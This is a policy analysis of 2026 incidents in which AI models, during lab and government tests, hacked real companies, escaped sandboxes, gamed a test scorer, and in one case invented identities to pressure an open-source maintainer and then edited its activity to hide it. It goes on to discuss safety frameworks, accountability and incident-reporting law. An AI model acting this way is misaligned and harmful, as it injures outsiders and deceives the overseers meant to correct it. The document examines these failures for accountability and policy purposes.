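Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. Sabin reports that it guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two, and that it stopped once it identified the companies as real. OpenAI reported one exploited website, and Meta reported one hacked company. Adding these victims together could count some twice, because Irregular says that several labs' models attacked the same domain.

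Irregular also says the whole problem came from a single test scenario, but according to Anthropic, each of the first three incidents involved a different scenario. The open connection may have been one issue, but the mistaken company name explains only some of the attacks.

The labs told the public at very different speeds.

| Lab | When it found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 23–24 July, from its own review | 30 July, from its own report |
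| OpenAI | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August, from its own report |
| Meta | Late July, according to Irregular | 5 August, when it confirmed a news report |
| Google | Late July, according to Irregular | 18 September, when it confirmed a news report |

The news site The Information broke the Meta story, as Fortune (2026) reported, and The Wall Street Journal broke the Google story. Google did not think the hacks required public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), but it did contact the affected companies. Irregular published its own account in mid-August, saying it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly, yet Google did not comment publicly for another five weeks.

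Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the incidents at the four labs had a common cause, one badly configured test environment, and so are a story about managing suppliers rather than about what models can do. The facts largely support her. A sealed network would have stopped every one of these break-ins, and checking the connection would have taken little effort.

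In July Anthropic took much the same view, calling its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software and set-up around a model.) It withdrew that judgement in September after more thorough analysis. Mythos 5 had noted early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most replays.

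On this reassessment, Anthropic is more responsible than its July account suggested. If a faulty set-up had fooled a well-behaved model, much of the responsibility would lie with whoever built the set-up. But if the model disregarded good evidence that its target was real, its training was also at fault, and Irregular had no part in the training. Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier models, so it cannot say they were entirely new.

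Irregular still bears considerable responsibility because it controlled the network, chose the name and earned money from the work. In its defence, it says these incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps, and that ordinary monitoring tools flag nearly everything in a log of simulated attacks. That explains why the break-ins were hard to spot during a test, but not why nobody checked beforehand whether the machines were online.

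The labs could have made the same check. Anthropic concedes that either company could have tested the connection or watched the logs, and thinks Claude would probably have stayed offline if the prompt had said which systems were in scope. It has promised to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is the right approach, because the victims had no dealings with Irregular and should not have to work out which company left the connection open. The lab and its contractor can decide between themselves who pays. Blunt Rochester made a similar point to Meta, calling such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

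### When the government runs the test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models for the British government. In late July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, on simulated networks. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

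In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when a security monitor detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped the runs within about an hour.

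AISI is the obvious candidate on the grounds of control, knowledge and ease of prevention. It chose the open connection, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable unless the agent went beyond its scope. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack, but AISI had not told them how they could use the internet. AISI already applied finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

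The case against AISI is weaker on grounds of benefit, because it does not sell models and the public gains from knowing what they can do. That may justify judging it more gently than a company that made the same mistake, though the tester's working for the state did not make the maintainer any less a target.

Anthropic's share of the responsibility is easier to see here than in the Irregular case, because several models were given the same exercise. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. The comparison is rough, since most of the actions came from one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Still, something about Mythos 5, which Anthropic trained, made a difference.

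Later work strengthened that conclusion. AISI replayed the scenario and reported in October that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*). When asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic's own review the same month, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

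AISI says it had not previously been clear that a model with alignment training (training meant to make it behave well) needed an explicit instruction not to deceive strangers. In effect, AISI was relying on Anthropic's training to keep the model within bounds. Anthropic says that running models without their usual safeguards is safe only if the test is properly contained, which here was AISI's job. This is the problem of many hands again, but between two organisations instead of inside one. A written agreement on who was responsible for what would have partly solved it.

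As a public body, AISI at least has an established forum for accountability. It belongs to a government department whose ministers answer to Parliament, and a parliamentary committee can question its officials in public. It also disclosed the incident a week after discovering it, far sooner than Google did in the Irregular case. But ministers and Parliament answer to British voters, and the maintainer of an affected open-source project may not be one of them. AISI says it contacted those affected and worked with GitHub to clear up what the agent had left behind. In its incident report, it promises tighter network controls and live monitoring, but does not mention compensation or consequences for anyone who approved the test.

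## What labs have promised, and when a promise can be enforced

Most frontier developers have written safety frameworks, which describe how they will keep dangerous models in check. These frameworks are the natural standard for judging a lab after something goes wrong. GovAI, a think tank that studies AI policy, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. In most cases, the company that wrote the framework also interprets it, checks its own compliance, and can rewrite it. A few laws now hold companies to parts of their frameworks.

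### How a safety framework works

A framework starts with capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model pose a new level of danger. The company tests its models against these thresholds. When a model crosses one, the company is supposed to have matching safeguards ready before going further. These might include filters against misuse or better protection of the model's weights against theft.

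The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. This requirement matters for cases like the July attack, which happened inside the company. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was by then preparing another version of the framework. The company had also paused its largest planned training run.

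Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns models that could automate research, above all AI research. The fourth, which is closest to loss of control, covers models with wide access to sensitive systems and enough independence and guile that they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. For such models, Anthropic plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months describing their abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk. It also recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that its models will not commit such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself but does not guarantee it.

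Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, calls its thresholds critical capability levels and runs tests meant to warn it before a model reaches one. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework added the risk that a model might interfere with its operators' ability to direct it or shut it down.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to go ahead | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | A governance body within the company |
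| Who may change the text | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company; a board committee sees material changes to the framework it wrote for regulators | The company |
| What happens after a loss of control | No set procedure; staff can report breaches of the policy, and Risk Reports must cover lapses in safeguards | Contain, investigate, fix the causes and check whether the law requires a report | It aims to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |

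OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the advisory group only makes recommendations and leadership decides. Leadership can therefore overrule an adviser's objection without anyone outside the company hearing about it.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in giving outsiders a role. The members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that rivals' models are just as risky, both the board and the trust must approve. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewer. METR reviewed part of one such report in October.

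But Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic also pays for a yearly third-party check, which covers whether the company followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes". It could pass that check by filing every report on time, even if it had accepted a high risk.

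Vague standards such as *sufficiently minimised*, which has no number attached, also weaken the promise. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted when the 2025 text came out, praised the text's clearer structure and its attention to misbehaving models inside the company. But it argued that the text "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

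### What OpenAI's framework required in July

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has the most complete instructions for responding to a loss of control. The company published it in May 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. The framework uses the EU Code's definition of loss of control and adds cases in which a model evades its developer's controls, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did two months later.

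It is much harder to say whether OpenAI broke this framework. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released, and internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that did most of the damage in July. The framework is also about severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and the July attack caused far less harm than that.

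Where the framework does apply, outsiders can check little of it. OpenAI wrote that it runs models in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default", meaning limited outgoing connections. That was accurate in a narrow sense in July, since the only deliberate opening was the package store through which the agents escaped. OpenAI also promised to triage, investigate and escalate possible incidents under an internal response plan. The framework gives no deadlines or severity levels from the plan, so outsiders cannot tell whether staff followed it when they let the test run continue on 27 June.

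Anthropic's policy would not have helped a victim any more, though Anthropic covers its legal duties in separate documents. Under the policy, if a staff member reports a breach, and the report proves true and involves a serious safety risk, Anthropic must tell its board and "may" tell the public. Neither company promises in these texts to compensate anyone.

Frameworks also rely heavily on tests that a lab runs before release, but the incidents of 2026 happened under different conditions. Alan Chan, a GovAI researcher quoted in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), said published evaluations may not have been "representative" of where labs had used the models. Even if the test results in a framework's supporting reports are accurate, the public may learn little from them about a model running inside a lab with its safeguards off.

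### Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral promise

Anthropic used to promise that it would keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, and that it would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. It ended that promise on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its policy. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to meeting the industry standard alone.

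Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, in which parties who each act sensibly on their own produce a result that is bad for everyone. If one careful lab stops while others carry on, the least careful labs set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The public then faces more risk than if the careful lab had kept going. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

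Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic itself judges the state of the race, and in a close race the conditions would almost never be met.

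GovAI defended the change with reservations, arguing that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow in practice. It added that the net effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how other companies react. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

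The criticism reached a much wider public in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision among their reasons. According to The Next Web's report *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first.

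The critics are right that Anthropic has dropped its promise to stop in the case where it matters most, when competitors are close behind and a lab has the most to lose by stopping. Anthropic's argument about rivals is still serious, and a promise that the company privately expected to break would have misled everyone. OpenAI had already made room for a similar exception. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that OpenAI said in 2025 it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If each lab's restraint depends on the restraint of the others, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them, which is the outcome Anthropic says it fears.

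The episode also shows how easily a lab can withdraw a voluntary promise. Anthropic's board approved a new text, the company published it with a list of changes, and the people who had relied on the old one had no obvious remedy. Courts sometimes enforce a promise because someone reasonably relied on it, but that claim is hard to bring when the document's author calls it voluntary and promises to keep revising it. Anthropic issued five versions in the first seven months of 2026.

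### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer of break-ins, President Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new official term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The text fills one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

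- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release, and that keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them

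The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Parts of this would address real failures. A team assigned to check OpenAI's monitors might have noticed that the July tests were running without them. A board committee in direct contact with that team would at least have made it harder for warnings to get lost before reaching the company's leaders, assuming those leaders would listen. The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

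Trump's voluntary AI safety accord sets out no consequences for companies that ignore it, and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found neither details nor an enforcement mechanism in the text. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could therefore pass a review that covers only a small part of its business.

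Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. The company would then have to answer to an outside body that would learn of a failure and could ask about it. A similar gap weakened the pledges that seven companies made to President Joe Biden in 2023. O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the pledges included some outside oversight but left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

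David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, defended the administration's approach by arguing that existing security laws would penalise companies that neglect the problem. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done. The vice president, JD Vance, presented the accord as a product of the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord and called it only "a start".

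### How the law can hold a lab to its word

California offers the most direct way to enforce a lab's promises. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. This duty applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to Merken and Scarcella (2026) in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. The company must also have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, which only the largest training runs reach. OpenAI and Anthropic both treat the law as applying to them. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fine, so a victim such as Hugging Face cannot bring its own case under SB 53.

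SB 53 requires a lab to follow the practices it describes in its published framework. If a lab writes that it will do something before releasing a model and then does not, the attorney general can enforce the commitment without proving that anyone was harmed. The lab can still change its framework, but it must publish and explain material changes within 30 days, and a later revision does not excuse an earlier breach. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, and requires labs to report certain incidents to the state.

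The law also gives companies a reason to draft cautiously, because each company writes the text that will bind it and precise promises are easier to break. OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and puts practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" in the separate Preparedness Framework. Anthropic likewise keeps its voluntary policy apart from its compliance documents. The most ambitious promises may therefore be outside the documents that California can most easily enforce.

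An early dispute concerned wording of this kind. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's published framework required safeguards at that rating against the model itself misbehaving, which OpenAI had not put in place before the release. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied. Fortune reported the accusation and said the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The framework OpenAI published in May doesn't tie particular safeguards to any of its risk tiers, so a similar complaint would now have less textual support.

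The maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, is also tiny for these companies. Basu cites a report that OpenAI was seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, more than a million times the fine. Fines for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit could force a company to hand over records it would prefer to keep private, which may worry a lab more than the money.

Federal consumer-protection law covers some promises that SB 53 leaves out. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and Merken and Scarcella note that this could include concealing known security weaknesses or making claims about safeguards that prove inaccurate. The claim could be in a blog post, an advertisement or a system card, not only in a safety framework, provided it was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them.

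The FTC's power over deceptive claims works best against a false statement of present fact. A lab that claimed to monitor all its internal tests when it did not would risk enforcement, but one that said it "aims" to monitor them, or that sincerely announced a plan and later dropped it, probably would not. The White House accord could matter here because it is easy to establish whether a company has an outside auditor, and a company that advertised its compliance without one would have made a plainly false claim. However, the FTC chooses which cases to bring, private citizens cannot sue under its statute, and a first violation usually leads to an order to stop, with fines for breaking the order. An administration that has told the labs to police themselves may be slow to use this power.

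The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A company can show that it meets those duties by signing and following the voluntary Code of Practice, or it can show this by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but is still bound by the Act.

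Signatories must write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these rules. This differs from posting a framework on a company's website because an outside body can compare the full text with what the company did. The AI Office can ask for documents, and the Commission can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure about the July attack insufficient and opened an investigation.

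### The case for voluntary rules

Voluntary frameworks came first, and GovAI observes that they served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Labs could write the frameworks early because they already had the models and the staff who understood them. Anthropic says that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous or which safeguards will then be enough. A legislature that fixed such details in 2023 might have required labs to spend years on the wrong tests. Companies can also correct mistakes quickly. OpenAI was tightening its sandboxes and rewriting its framework within weeks of the July attack, while Congress was still debating its response.

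Penalties could also make companies less open. Anthropic publishes goals it might miss and promises to grade itself on them publicly. If every missed goal could bring a fine, its lawyers would advise it to publish easier goals, or none. The cautious drafting of the legal frameworks suggests this is already happening.

These are good reasons to let companies write much of the technical detail, but much weaker reasons to let them alone judge whether they have complied. SB 53 already separates the two, since a lab can revise its framework whenever it learns something but must follow the version in force. The risk that companies will make timid promises is a reason to set a legal minimum for all frameworks, while leaving room for more ambitious goals that companies aren't fined for missing.

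OpenAI had plenty of expertise, but that did not prevent the July attack either. Before the tests restarted, nobody outside the company could ask whether it had acted on the warnings it already had.

Anthropic's own reasoning also points towards binding rules. If a careful lab would lose too much by stopping alone, only a rule that covers its rivals can solve the problem. Anthropic accepts this in its policy, writing that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. But under the accord it signed in September, each company still makes that decision for itself.

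## When US law makes a lab report to government

Labs write their own safety frameworks, but three US states now decide which accidents labs must report to them. California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will require the same from 1 January 2027. Federal law imposes no general duty to report. The states define these incidents so narrowly that OpenAI may not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face to California.

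### The three state laws

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California law in an archive of AI legislation, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury"
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
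- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to undermine that company's "controls or monitoring", outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and does so "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to property damage of "more than one billion dollars". The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

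New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat this definition almost word for word. The first three kinds of incident count only once the harm has happened, and the property threshold is $1 billion. Press summaries have made the definition sound stricter than it is. Capitol News Illinois, for example, gave the property threshold as $1 million and wrote that developers must report incidents that "could cause harm".

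| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty begins | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that one has occurred |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
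| First yearly summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

In all three states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York and Illinois also allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

The reports can be very short. The states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. They do not ask about causes, victims or earlier warnings. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face could have sent one to California in July. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review any others.

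### Whether the July attack qualified

Only California's law was in force in July. A few days after OpenAI admitted its models' part in the attack, Arnold and Llerena quickly ruled out the first three kinds of incident in the law's definition. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The third kind, loss of control, requires an injury, so it would not have applied even if OpenAI had agreed that it lost control. None of the three laws defines "loss of control".

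That leaves the fourth kind, which requires several conditions to hold at once. The first is deception. Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen information. But they also thought the models might simply have used every means they had, and at the time nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

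METR's later finding that the agents aimed to trick the test's scorer makes deception more plausible, but a program for marking answers probably doesn't count as "controls or monitoring". The control that mattered was the sandbox, and the agents escaped it by exploiting software flaws, which is more like breaking a lock than deceiving someone.

The condition about testing is easier to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena found no sign that ExploitGym's makers had planned for an attack on a real company, so OpenAI would have struggled to argue that the test was meant to produce this behaviour.

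Arnold and Llerena expected the last condition, increased catastrophic risk, to be the hardest to meet. Better hacking skills increase the risk, but so do most improvements in AI, and an attack that injured nobody and cost little falls far short of mass casualties. Still, there is a reasonable case that the July incident met the condition, which requires a demonstration of higher risk rather than actual damage. The law lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control as routes to catastrophe, and the July agents did both. They also gained administrator-level control of several server clusters at a company whose software many others use.

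A good lawyer could have argued either side, and the company decides first. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no breakout so far had clearly met the states' definition. The wording also excludes some clear cases of deception, such as the false identities that Mythos 5 used in the British government's test, because the fourth kind covers only deception of "the frontier developer".

Even if the duty had applied, California would have gained little from it. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its models were responsible, so it would have had until 4 August to report, but it told the public on 21 July, in more detail than the state's form requires. A report would have been far more useful in late June, when staff found agents using the package store to get into the research network, but no state law came close to requiring one then.

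Federal law did not fill the gap. Merken and Scarcella note that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. OpenAI and Anthropic were private in July. Google and Meta are public, but a break-in at someone else's small company is unlikely to matter much to their shareholders. A lab that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if there is no data breach, no effect on investors, no harm to consumers and no special rule for its industry.

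### How New York's definition became narrower

New York's legislature originally passed a broader bill. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it required labs to report any event suggesting that a model could cause critical harm. Examples included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and unauthorised access to a model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. The July attack would have fitted that definition much more easily.

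Governor Kathy Hochul had the bill rewritten. Alex Bores, the state assembly member who sponsored it, blamed pressure from Big Tech, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. He also said leading figures in the AI industry funded a $100 million advertising campaign against him.

The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presented the result more favourably, as going further than California's law. It pointed to the 72-hour deadline, the duty to report on a reasonable belief, and the new office, which can issue rules and is funded by fees on developers. These advantages affect how quickly a lab must report and to whom, but they do not widen the range of events it must report.

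The texts support Bores's claim that the law became narrower, but they don't show why. Using California's definition also simplifies compliance, and Illinois later adopted it too. California had its own reasons for restraint, as Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a much more ambitious bill in 2024. A California State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach". New York's office may be able to clarify the rule on deception, but it probably can't remove an injury requirement that the legislature wrote into the law.

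### Harm, near misses or surprises

Requiring a report only after harm occurs has practical advantages, because an injury is easier to verify than a model's deception and agencies will receive few reports. However, if an AI model kills 50 people, the state will find out even if no law requires a report. Arnold and Llerena add that reporting is supposed to produce the information needed to judge whether a risk has grown. But the rule on deception requires the company to make that judgement before it reports.

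The alternative is to include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting in nine safety-critical industries. It counts at least eight voluntary programmes that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs for pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, technicians and others. In the best-known scheme, NASA collects the reports and removes people's names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for honest mistakes that people report promptly, which gives pilots good reason to describe their own errors.

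Nuclear power relies more on mandatory reporting. The operator of a US plant must usually send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a written report within 60 days of discovering certain events, including failures that could have stopped a safety system from working, even if nothing else went wrong. The operator must explain the causes, say what it has done to fix them and list any known similar events at the plant. The commission publishes these reports. A comparable rule for AI would have required OpenAI to describe the warnings of May and June.

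The nuclear model suits AI labs better in most respects. Aviation depends on huge numbers of people who each see a small part of the system, while a few companies hold nearly all the records about frontier models. Under a voluntary scheme, the labs that are already the most open would report the most. Still, the aviation model would suit individual staff who notice something wrong and fear for their jobs.

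It may be best to have separate reporting systems for learning from accidents and for holding companies accountable for them. Wei and Heim found that few systems try to do both, because the threat of a fine discourages people from volunteering information. A lab could be required to report, and its staff could have their own confidential channel.

Arnold and Llerena propose that labs instead report what would most change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as something unexpected, a sign of advanced ability in a dangerous field, or a failure of safety or security. Loss of control and deception would still be reportable, but a lab's duty to report could begin before it had established either.

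This is a sensible aim for a regulator but a poor instruction to a company, which cannot know what officials already understand. It would also be hard to fine a lab for misjudging what would surprise someone else. Arnold and Llerena would partly solve this by giving an agency limited power to write the rules, so that it could add new kinds of event as they appear and drop old ones once it understands them.

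The basic trigger for a report should be a fact that staff can establish the same day. The law could require a lab to report whenever a model reaches an outside system the lab meant to keep it out of, or gains administrator-level control of an internal one without permission. Staff would not first need to decide whether the model was deceptive or how close the incident came to catastrophe. Under that rule, OpenAI's first report would have been due soon after a team noticed forbidden internet access in late May.

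### Too many reports, or too few

A broader duty to report could overwhelm regulators. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of security incidents, and a state office that received a separate report on each one could easily miss the few that mattered. A lab could instead report individually on events that affected outsiders or gave a model control of an important system, and send regular totals for the rest. Officials could then see whether the totals were rising. A large volume of reports can also be manageable with enough staff. NASA's aviation reporting scheme, for example, receives roughly 100,000 a year.

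The burden of reporting is a smaller problem. Arnold and Llerena suggest that if a full report would interfere with the response to an incident, a lab could send a brief notice and provide the details afterward. The lab would have to investigate a serious incident anyway. New York and Illinois will charge large developers to run the states' reporting systems, so taxpayers need not pay for them.

Leaks are a stronger concern, because a useful report may describe flaws that an attacker could exploit. All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. But too much secrecy can keep a warning from reaching the people who could act on it. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to share information with capable federal bodies and alert vulnerable companies. They also want public discussion where possible, since outside experts helped make sense of the July attack within days.

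The most troubling objection is that requiring labs to report what they discover rewards them for discovering less. California's 15-day deadline starts when a lab discovers an incident, and even the stricter New York and Illinois rules depend on what the developer has learned. Anthropic found its January break-in only months later, when it reviewed old records. A lab that never looked would have had nothing to report and would have seemed safer.

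For this reason, a law that requires labs to report problems should also require them to look for problems. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that if the law sets no minimum standard for risk assessments, a company that must report the results has a reason to do them badly or not at all. For tests of dangerous capabilities, the minimum should include keeping complete logs and checking them, which OpenAI's monitors were not doing in July. The law could also reduce penalties for a lab that promptly reports a problem it found itself, while keeping full penalties for hiding one.

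### Models that never leave the lab

Under state law, officials learn more about released models than about those a lab keeps for itself. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. Deployment means making the model available to others, but does not include giving it to an outside company mainly for testing. OpenAI might therefore never have had to publish a report on the unreleased prototype involved in the July attack. The tests that Irregular ran for four labs did not count as deployment.

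Large frontier developers must send California and New York summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. In California, a developer can set another reasonable schedule by itself, but New York's office must agree to any change. The laws require a summary of "any assessment" the developer makes, so if the assessment is thin, the summary will be too. They do not require a list of unreleased models or notice that a lab is running one with its safeguards off.

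The states also differ on how officials may share these summaries. New York's office can pass them to other parts of government. California and Illinois restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and don't expressly allow agencies to pass them on, as they do for incident reports. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, because the summaries may contain some of the most important information for national security, and a state emergency agency is poorly placed to act on it.

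Labs are likely to be the first users of their own best models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get, and the gap between internal and public models could widen as labs use AI to speed up their research. Regular reports on internal models would help with this, and METR has argued that they would also relieve the pressure to rush an assessment just before a release. To be useful, the reports should list which models are running, what they can access and which monitors are switched on.

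### The bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) comes closest to the kind of reporting duty that was needed in July. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June, the day before OpenAI's agents took control of the package store. He called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to Merken and Scarcella. The bill would give developers of designated models seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain behaviour, including attempts to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access to systems, even if no one was hurt.

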